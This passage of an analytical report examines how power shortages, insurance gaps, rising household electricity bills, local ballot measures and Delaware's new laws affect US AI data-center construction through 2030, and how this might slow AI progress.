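| Marsh | Grid upgrades can take years longer than construction | Helped arrange Meta's tower of more than $2 billion |
| Aon | Lost income, contractor credit and power are the next problems | Runs a $5 billion data center program |
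| Gallagher | Policies often don't cover outages without damage | Sells risk advice and arranges cover for projects worth over $1 billion |
| Lockton | Insurers cover conventional risks adequately, but power remains a concern | Arranges cover through its data center practice |
| Willis | Many firms may be buying too much cover | Advises clients on how much to buy |

The brokers agree that power is a growing risk, but their agreement only weakly supports Howden's findings because they all benefit when clients worry about that risk. Statements that could reduce a broker's sales are more persuasive. Nelson said that most projects Lockton sees are well below the market's limit, and Willis told clients that they may be over-insured. For campuses that open in stages, Gallagher lists the handover from construction to operation as a gap in cover, while Nelson said it is not a gap but needs attention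 in advance.

Howden's growth rates are easier to trust than its warnings about insurance because anyone can check the rates against public grid data. A developer has to read its own policy to judge a gap in cover. A developer who bought ordinary delay-in-start-up cover after hearing about the 72-month delay could still be uninsured for it.

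## Electricity bills, local votes and new state laws

A developer with power and insurance may still face opposition from people living near the site. Arshad called this a second hurdle for data centers, after the slow grid, and linked it to rising household electricity prices. A Columbia University review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) found that those prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking it from 2019 to 2024. The review, which Google's charitable arm supported, attributed the rise to several regional causes rather than to demand alone.

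### How data centers affect a household bill

The average US household paid about 18.3 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in July 2026, according to federal data cited in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, a fairly typical month's use of 1,000 kWh costs $183.

Wholesale prices, which suppliers pay for electricity, account for 30% to 50% of a household bill, Arshad wrote, or $55 to $92 of the $183. Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant they need usually sets the price paid to all of them. When a data center's demand forces an operator to start a costlier plant, other customers' suppliers pay the higher price too.

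In PJM's region, suppliers also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price of this capacity rose from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day in 2024, according to Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, who modeled the effects of data center growth on the grid. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak, the cost would rise from about $2 to $16 a month, or from 1% to 9% of a $183 bill. Suppliers usually include this cost in their electricity prices, so it may already be part of Arshad's 30% to 50%.

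Data centers caused much of the increase in capacity costs. PJM's independent market monitor put their contribution at more than $23 billion, according to the Delaware Public Advocate's *HB 445 Talking Points for Legislature* (2026). That total covers several years of supply, and businesses pay part of it.

The rest of a household bill pays mainly for transmission lines, local distribution wires and the utility's other costs. Of these, large data centers mostly increase transmission costs, which are usually a smaller part of the bill than distribution costs. Utilities recover the cost of a new line over decades, so it raises household bills more slowly than a jump in wholesale prices does.

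*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) compares how data centers in Texas would raise household bills through wholesale prices and through transmission costs. If developers built 371 announced projects, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices would account for about $11 of that and transmission for about $5. The monthly increase would be $9.20 if developers could build new gas plants near the data centers, and $18.70 if data centers paid no share of transmission costs.

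Many announced projects will never open, so these amounts are probably too high for 2030. The split between wholesale prices and transmission is more useful because it suggests that making data centers pay for their own lines would prevent less than a third of the increase.

### The Cornell study and other estimates of higher prices

In a study published in Nature Energy, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated how data centers affected wholesale electricity prices in 2025. According to Arshad, they found that data centers raised prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. If suppliers passed on the full 20%, household bills would rise by less, 6% to 10%, because wholesale prices are only part of the bill.

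The study covered four grids, and the two examples suggest that California's and Texas's were among them. Across all four, data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, leaving other customers to pay $5.13 billion. One year's figures may exaggerate the long-run subsidy, since a new data center can keep paying toward a power line for decades. But if it closes early, other customers will have to pay even more.

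Feng and You found that the costs fall hardest on lower-income and rural households. Poorer households generally spend a larger share of their income on electricity, so even an equal price increase would hurt them more.

Estimates of what households have actually paid are smaller. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Harvard and University of Pennsylvania researchers. They estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices at the utilities they studied by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industrial customers. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay $1.70 more. EconoTimes reported that an MIT working paper put the increase in household rates at 2.1%, which would be just under $4 on a $183 bill.

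Forecasts are much higher. Researchers at North Carolina State University expect data centers to raise electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally over about three and a half years, and by up to 57% in some places, according to AlphaGalileo's *New Study Looks at the Impact of Data Centers on Power Bills*. The increase depends heavily on where developers build.

### Why some studies find lower bills

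Data centers can also lower bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 reduced the average household's rates by about 6%. Two of the three work for EPRI, a utility research body.

A simple comparison between states can't settle the question, because developers may choose states where electricity is already cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would go. Highways help predict this partly because fiber-optic cables often run beside them, and a 1947 plan shouldn't otherwise affect electricity prices today. The method could still mislead if highways also attracted factories and warehouses that changed prices, though the researchers tried to account for this by controlling for each state's population and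 economic output. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase.

They attribute this to a utility's large fixed costs, which a new customer helps pay. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kWh. Fuel and other running costs add 4 cents. The table shows what happens when the utility expects data centers to buy another 2 TWh, assuming the higher demand would raise running costs to 4.5 cents.

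| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents |
| Data centers use spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 12.8 cents |
| Utility has to build for them | $1.3 billion | 12 TWh | 15.3 cents |
| Utility builds, but they never arrive | $1.3 billion | 10 TWh | 17.0 cents |

The amounts are illustrative, but they help explain why the studies disagree. Watten and colleagues studied years when much of the country had spare capacity, and they warned that supply constraints could reverse their result. Feng and You studied 2025, after capacity had become scarce in some regions. They also measured local wholesale prices, while Watten and colleagues measured statewide average retail prices, which include the savings from sharing fixed costs.

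Watten and colleagues found that Virginia's household electricity prices rose at close to the average rate between 2019 and 2024, although data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the state's household prices had risen by more than 13% in a year. A study ending in 2024 would have missed that increase, though the increase doesn't prove that data centers were responsible.

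Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle also found that states with rapid demand growth had lower prices between 2019 and 2024. They attributed rising rates mainly to the cost of poles, wires and protection against disasters, according to coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). This correlation is weaker evidence than the highway study, but it supports the view that data centers were not the main cause of higher bills before 2025.

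The last row of the table is the outcome Watten warned about in his interview with Fortune. If utilities build for AI companies that never arrive, the remaining customers will have to cover the cost.

### The ballot measures of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters decided measures on data centers in 41 local contests and favored limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026) listed the measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election site Ballotpedia.

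| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centers | 6 | Rejected |
| Nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
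| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Rejected |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and approved 11 of the 17 bans. In Grove City, near Columbus, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Almost any new AI data center would exceed the power limit.

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital already had permission to build there, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centers, so Greenwood's headline overstates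 it. Supporters of the measure blamed their defeat largely on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Counts of the measures differ slightly. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quoted a Fortune article that put the total at 45 and also gave Harwood as the only exception.

Residents are most likely to organize a vote where a project has already angered them, so these votes don't measure national opinion. A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a better measure of it. The survey found last summer that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, including 70% of those under 30, Arshad reported. Opposition is widespread, but well short of the near-unanimous results on November 3.

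Lower electricity bills wouldn't satisfy all the opponents. Harwood residents had also complained about noise, water use, air quality, traffic and the loss of their town's character.

### Special tariffs for large customers

Utilities usually set one price for each group of customers, based on the average cost of serving that group. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a newer approach, in which a utility charges each large customer for the costs that customer adds. The customer signs a long contract and takes responsibility for the infrastructure built to serve it.

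A minimum payment protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it reserved. Suppose a campus reserves 500 MW and agrees to pay for at least 80% of it. If it uses only 200 MW, it still pays for 400 MW. Without the minimum, the utility might have to recover the difference from its other customers.

The protection ends when the contract does, or sooner if the customer can't pay. If the campus closes after a 15-year contract but the utility is recovering the line's cost over 40 years, other customers could have to pay the rest. Dominion Energy, which serves the most data centers in the US, has acknowledged to its regulator that these tariffs can't eliminate the risk of a customer leaving.

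Large-customer tariffs also don't stop data centers from raising wholesale prices. The campaign group Food & Water Watch argues in *Bidding Against Bezos* that special rates don't address the root cause of higher prices. The Texas model supports that argument, because more than two thirds of its projected increase came from wholesale prices.

Seven large technology companies voluntarily promised to pay more of these costs when they signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, Watten and colleagues noted. State regulators still have to write the rules that make data centers pay.

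### Delaware's own-power law

In Delaware, a single proposed data center would use 8.7 TWh of electricity a year, compared with 11.3 TWh for all the state's present customers, according to the Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Bills to Protect Residents from Data Center Energy Costs* (2026). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that an independent analysis found that all the proposed data centers together could double the state's electricity use and raise wholesale prices by as much as 80%.

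On August 26, Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 445, which the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) describes as a requirement to "bring your own generation". Its sponsor called it the first such law passed by a state legislature. The law applies to data centers of 30 megawatts or more, according to BillTrack50's *DE HB445* (2026).

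A data center must produce or buy enough electricity to cover all its annual use. If it can't when it opens, it has ten years to meet the requirement. *Delaware General Assembly roundup* (Marble, 2026) reported that the power can come from nearby states, although the original bill required it to come from Delaware. Part of the power must be renewable, under a state standard that rises to 40% by 2035, and nuclear power counts toward that share. Separate rules require a quarter of a data center's backup power to be renewable, or half if the site opens without its full supply.

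The law lets data centers buy electricity from someone else instead of building power plants on their own sites, although WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026) reported that they must generate their own "clean" energy. Only part of the electricity has to be renewable. Matching annual use also doesn't guarantee power at every hour. A data center could count electricity from a solar farm and still rely on the grid at night, so the law may do more to lower average wholesale prices than to ease a shortage on a winter evening.

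Meyer also signed House Bill 233, which creates a separate rate class for large users. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 233* (2026) directs regulators to charge each large user, wherever possible, for the lines, reserve capacity and studies it requires. Regulators must approve a service agreement before a large user connects. In an emergency, utilities cut off these users first unless they have built new generation in the state. Another bill denies them tax credits for creating jobs.

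Critics in both parties questioned whether the legislature needed to act so quickly. Republican senator Eric Buckson argued that lawmakers should take time to "get the bill right" unless they wanted to ban data centers altogether. He proposed a seven-month moratorium, which Senate Democrats rejected.

Delaware can't fully protect its residents from the costs of data centers in other states. It belongs to PJM's market, so a large data center in Virginia or Ohio can raise capacity prices in Delaware even if every data center in Delaware supplies its own power.

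### Which policies speed up construction

Of these policies, minimum payments are the most likely to help serious developers. They discourage speculative applications, as in Ohio, and give the utility more confidence to order equipment. But a smaller developer may be unable to provide the financial guarantees the utility wants.

The effect of an own-power law depends on its deadline. A state that requires a working power plant before connection would delay developers who haven't secured turbines. Delaware avoids much of that delay by allowing ten years. A data center that opens there in 2028 could wait until 2038 to cover all its electricity use, but households could face higher prices in the meantime. The law will also raise some developers' costs, because on-site power generally costs more than grid power.

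States can reward developers who bring power early. Delaware regulators will look more favorably on applications from these developers under House Bill 233, according to the Delaware Public Advocate's *HB 233 Talking Points for Legislature* (2026). The bill will also slow construction at first, because a large data center can't connect until new rates are in place, and utilities have 180 days to propose them. If Delmarva Power, the state's main utility, takes all 180 days, it will file in late February 2027, and regulators will still have to review the proposal.

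Bans and moratoriums slow construction most directly. A requirement for voter approval adds the risk that voters will reject a project after the developer has spent years on it. The developer can move to another town, but would then need new permits and a new grid study.

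## Whether a power shortage could halt AI construction by 2030

Slow grid connections, scarce turbines and local opposition can each delay a data center's opening. TechRadar's headline about a "grinding halt by 2030" is a much larger claim about the whole industry. Coverage of the power shortage often confuses three outcomes that need different evidence: data centers opening late, the industry growing more slowly, and construction stopping.

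| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers open late | Opening dates well after the developers' own schedules, with power as the cause | Long queues of connection requests |
| Growth slows | Fewer gigawatts opening each year, or a falling growth rate | Missed plans, which may have been unrealistic |
| Construction stops | Almost no new projects starting anywhere in the country, while customers still want them | A freeze in one region, or a fall in demand for AI |

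Data center openings can reach a record even in a year when half of all projects open late, if developers started enough of them. Growth can also slow a great deal without construction halting. According to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), developers opened 6.4 GW of US data centers in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025. The bank's figures imply a total of about 45 GW at the end of 2025. If developers kept opening 8.5 GW a year through 2030, construction would continue at its 2025 pace and the total would nearly double to about 88 GW, but annual growth would fall from 23% in 2025 to 11% in 2030.

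### The case for a serious limit

Howden doubts that data centers can find 110 GW outside the grid, and the fuel requirement alone supports that doubt. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the commodities firm Marex, calculates that an efficient gas plant burns 57 to 60 million cubic feet a year for each megawatt of constant demand. At that rate, supplying 110 GW would take 17 to 18 billion cubic feet a day, nearly a fifth of US gas consumption.

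But the 110 GW depends on data centers keeping a constant share of the grid, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that their share of peak summer demand will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027.

In June, Gartner (2026) issued a broader warning, forecasting that the world's data centers will need 290 GW in 2030, up from 104 GW in 2025, and that grid supply will be too small for the data centers that companies want to build. Its analyst Linglan Wang said that power already limits AI capacity. TechRadar covered that forecast too, and its headline, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026), used the word "halt" five months before the Howden story.

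Gartner's announcement doesn't predict a halt and implies growth of about 23% a year through 2030. Gartner also expects data centers' electricity use to more than double, from 565 TWh in 2026 to over 1,200 TWh in 2030, which can happen only if most of the needed power becomes available.

Liu (刘, 2026) reported in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a review for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecasts US data centers will need 97 GW by 2028 and supply will fall 70 GW short. On-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW. That would leave a third of the demand without power, enough to slow growth sharply, but the data centers that make up the other two thirds could still go ahead.

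Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, gives a more detailed argument in the AI publication Transformer. Her warning is mainly about the 2030s. If US AI data centers grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and then grow tenfold again by 2035, they will need 500 GW, more electricity than all US customers buy today. Companies would have to start paying now for the equipment to supply that power.

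Manufacturers have good reason to hesitate. Energy companies added more than 200 GW of US power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand disappeared. ABB, a leading maker of transformers, closed factories and laid off 10% of its transformer staff. Horton sees three possible futures: companies invest early enough, the country decides to slow AI down, or growth slows "without anyone deciding it should".

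Horton also argues that developers can't avoid the problem with private networks of solar panels and batteries. She thinks these could power a 100 MW site, but a gigawatt site needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Ansar and colleagues cite a much shorter average wait of 128 weeks, from Wood Mackenzie. With that wait, a transformer ordered in January 2027 would arrive in mid-2029, in time for a 2030 opening.

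Her starting point of 5 GW looks low. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. If even a third of those chips were in the US, they would need 10 GW. Reaching 50 GW by 2030 would then take fivefold growth. Another five years at the same pace would lead to 250 GW in 2035, which is half of Horton's figure but still an enormous amount to build.

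Kathryn Burke's forecast that 50% to 60% of projects will overrun concerns only lateness. Arshad quoted no prediction from her that they would fail.

### Power's share of the cost

Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It makes this case in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", a December 2025 article by Ho, Edelman and colleagues in its research collection *AI energy use*.

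The economic case for that view is that electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, put the cost of the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion. The $40 billion appears to cover only Nvidia chips, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. JLL's figures suggest another $12 billion per gigawatt for the buildings.

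The table spreads the cost of the chips over five years and the buildings over 20. It assumes the site draws a full gigawatt all year, or 8.76 TWh, and pays either $80 per megawatt-hour for grid power or $165 for on-site power, in line with S&P Global's estimates.

| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Grid power | On-site power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Buildings | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
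| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Total | $8.0 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Electricity's share | 9% | 17% |

Paying twice as much for power therefore raises the total cost by only about 9%. That figure depends on how long the chips last. Grid electricity would make up about 6% of the total if the company replaced the chips after three years, and about 12% if they lasted seven years. The table leaves out interest and staff costs, and including them would lower electricity's share further.

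There is a limit to what a company can pay for power, however. Suppose the site brings in $11 billion a year, the middle of Pandey and colleagues' range, and the company pays 8% interest on an average debt of half the $45 billion it spent. After interest and the cost of the chips and buildings, it would have about $1.9 billion left for electricity, or roughly $220 per megawatt-hour, which is well above the price of on-site power. At $10 billion in revenue, it could afford only about $105 per megawatt-hour and would lose money using on-site power.

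Liu reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a far higher revenue figure, saying that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data center costs about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. Huang may have been counting sales of AI services rather than rent for computing. Nvidia also sells the chips, so he may have an interest in a high estimate.

A company can pay to move ahead of others in the queue for turbines, but this can't increase the number of turbines delivered next year. More spending can lead manufacturers to raise production over several years, and there are signs that this is happening. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 GW of firm orders in the supply chain for on-site power. With spare units adding 10% to 43% to the capacity needed, that equipment would reliably supply 52 to 68 GW.

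That is more than twice the 20 to 25 GW that seems likely by 2030 based on S&P Global's forecast. Some of the equipment may arrive after 2030 or go to other countries, and a generator can't be used until it has a permit and a gas supply. But *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) also projected that on-site power would serve at least half of the data centers opening each year by 2028. If so, 20 to 25 GW is too low, although even 68 GW would be far short of 110 GW.

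Companies can also build abroad. Ansar and colleagues point to Norway and Sweden, which have plenty of renewable power, and to the Gulf states, which have gas, sunshine and governments that approve projects quickly. The Gulf has become riskier since Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers there. Epoch AI's Josh You wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI construction but could disrupt Gulf investment. Building abroad would let AI companies keep growing, but growth in the US would still be slower.

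### Plans and results in 2025 and 2026

Developers have often missed their schedules, and the proportion of late projects seems to be rising. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centers due to open within a year have historically opened on time. It expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to open on time, and 50% of the capacity due over the next two years.

The data firm Sightline Climate found similar results worldwide. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's warning that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. As of February, up to 11 GW of them showed no visible signs of construction, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gave the same estimate of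 up to half in July.

These forecasts broadly agree with Burke's. Burke expects 50% to 60% of projects to be late, while Goldman Sachs expects 50% to 60% of capacity to be on time, which leaves 40% to 50% that would not be.

Developers plan to open much more US data center capacity in 2027 than they have started building. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) says that IIR Energy, which tracks energy projects, expected 37 GW to open that year, but developers of about 20 GW had not begun clearing land by August 4, 2026. The median project opens 18 months after land clearing begins, so SynMax, another data firm, expects only a little over 20 GW to open in 2027.

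| Source | Projects | Planned | Result or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansar and colleagues | Main North American markets, 2024 | Over 3 GW | 1.7 GW opened |
| Goldman Sachs | US, 2025 | Not given | 8.5 GW opened |
| Latitude Media | World, 2025 | 110 projects | 26% late |
| Goldman Sachs | US, first quarter of 2026 | Not given | 2.2 GW opened |
| Horton | Large US campuses due in 2026 | 12 GW | A third under construction |
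| Business Report | US, 2027 | 37 GW | A little over 20 GW expected |

The 2024 shortfall may look worse than it was, because Ansar and colleagues compared the capacity that opened that year with the capacity under construction, some of which developers may never have planned to finish in 2024.

None of these results shows growth stopping. Developers opened 8.5 GW in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and at their first-quarter pace they would open 8.8 GW in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, but it is unclear whether those figures already allow for delays. If they don't, applying the bank's own delay rates would reduce them to about 9 GW and 18 GW. Developers would still open about twice as much capacity in 2027 as in 2025.

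Liu cited a website that tracks US data centers and lists 49.2 GW in operation, 69.6 GW under construction and 276.3 GW planned. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center, measured by power, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Delays and cancellations caused by power

Sources disagree about how much of the delay is due to power. Business Report calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle and says that about 600 GW of proposed projects have yet to secure it. Goldman Sachs found that shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay. Both could be right, because a project without a power supply may never get a construction schedule, while a missing transformer can still delay a project that has one. An analyst could also classify a late transformer as either a power or an equipment problem.

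Projects also face delays for reasons that have little to do with the grid. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes local opposition and shortages of skilled workers that threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. BloombergNEF's Mark Daly told Latitude Media that first-time developers sponsor most new projects, which makes delays more likely. S&P Global reported that opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

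Well-documented cancellations for lack of power are harder to find. The clearest recent dispute involves a large data center in New Mexico. Liu reported that regulators had blocked a permit for the gas pipeline meant to supply it. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a warning that events outside a company's control may affect a contract. Oracle will delay its payments if the site doesn't open on time in 2028, but it has not canceled the project.

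Ansar and colleagues use an out-of-date description when they list Stargate, the $500 billion program that includes the Abilene campus, under "outright cancellations". They also report that Stargate stalled in mid-2025 because of disputes between partners and gaps in financing, then recovered. By April 2026, Epoch AI had found 0.3 GW running in Abilene and six more US sites under construction, and projected more than 9 GW by 2029.

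Some data centers have been finished before they could get enough electricity to run. Ansar and colleagues describe data halls that sat idle for months because substation equipment was late, and cite a report that nearly 100 MW of data center capacity in Silicon Valley could stay empty for years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes chips sitting idle for lack of power. But 100 MW is only about 1% of the capacity that opened in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a national count of idle chips.

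Technology companies complain about power but keep spending. Liu reported that Elon Musk has called power the main bottleneck for US AI, and that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing lists it as a major business risk. A prospectus has to list many risks, so the mention is weak evidence of how serious the problem is. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck.

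Spending is better evidence of what companies expect. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Arshad cited a Citigroup forecast that large technology companies will spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029. Some of that spending reflects higher prices, and companies can buy chips before they have the power to run them. Still, a company that expected construction to stop would have little reason to commit so much.

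### Where power has stopped construction

Power shortages have halted data center construction before, but only in particular places. By 2021, data centers around Dublin were using as much power as the local grid could supply, and Irish regulators stopped new connections there although many proposals were waiting. Ansar and colleagues describe a de facto halt that lasted until 2025. Ireland now requires new data centers to have their own generation or flexible demand. Singapore had a moratorium on new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and parts of West London were expected to have no room for large new connections until 2035.

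Goldman Sachs expects that US grids in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest may have to turn some data centers away. It also expects little construction in Tennessee, New England and Florida, where supply is already very tight. The bank is more optimistic about Texas, where developers are adding many power plants, although ICF found no spare capacity there for demand growth beyond 2027.

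Developers turned away in one region can try another, and they already do. In 2024, customers took up 706 MW of additional data center space in Atlanta, the first time it exceeded Northern Virginia. Ansar and colleagues attribute this partly to easier access to power. Construction would halt nationally only if every region ran out of grid capacity at about the same time and developers also couldn't get on-site generators or accept flexible connections. That is very unlikely by 2030, because utilities are still connecting data centers and manufacturers are still delivering generators.

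A political decision or a collapse in demand could stop construction much faster than a power shortage could. Horton noted that New York state has paused new data centers and that members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a federal pause for sites above 20 MW. If customers stopped paying for AI, developers would cancel projects even where power was plentiful.

### The effect on AI progress

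A power shortage would probably slow AI progress less than it would slow construction, because new chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. At that rate, if data centers got no additional power between 2026 and 2030 but replaced all their chips with the latest models, they could do nearly four times as much computing. At the 26% annual rate Epoch AI found for a broader group of chips, they could do about two and a half times as much.

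Companies are also finding ways to train better models with less computing. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited algorithms with much of the recent improvement.

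The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a discussion of Kaplan's figures on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 0.08 TWh of electricity, less than 1/2,000 of what US data centers used in 2024. This assumes that a modern chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A 1 GW site could power about 333,000 such chips and finish the run in three and a half days. Real runs use fewer chips for longer, but the total energy would be similar.

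Larger training runs don't have to depend on one local grid. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov describe a 10 GW run spread across about a dozen sites. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites combine their results before every update to the model. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build single sites of several gigawatts before trying this.

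Final training runs are only part of what AI companies do with their chips. Researchers also need them to test new ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

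Labor includes work done by AI. If a shortage left a company with half the research computing it would otherwise have had, progress would be 27% slower. If labor doubled while computing stayed constant, progress would speed up by 46%, compared with 100% if both doubled. These results are rough because the exponents are estimates.

Tadepalli used the model to estimate that AI itself caused less than 50% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, not the 80% estimated by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. His figure accounts for the extra computing that Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers supplied. If he is right, a shortage of computing would slow research more than METR's estimate implies.

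Earlier research gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to train two large models and concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow such innovation dramatically. But the computing needed to develop the most demanding innovations doubled each year, so a limit that does little harm now could matter more by 2030. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some important advances work well even with few chips, while others, including the transformer design behind today's language models, depend on a lot of computing.

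AI companies short of power would also have to choose between research and customers, since both need the same chips. They could raise prices, limit how much customers use, or run fewer experiments. Turning customers away would protect research at first, but it would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips and power plants.
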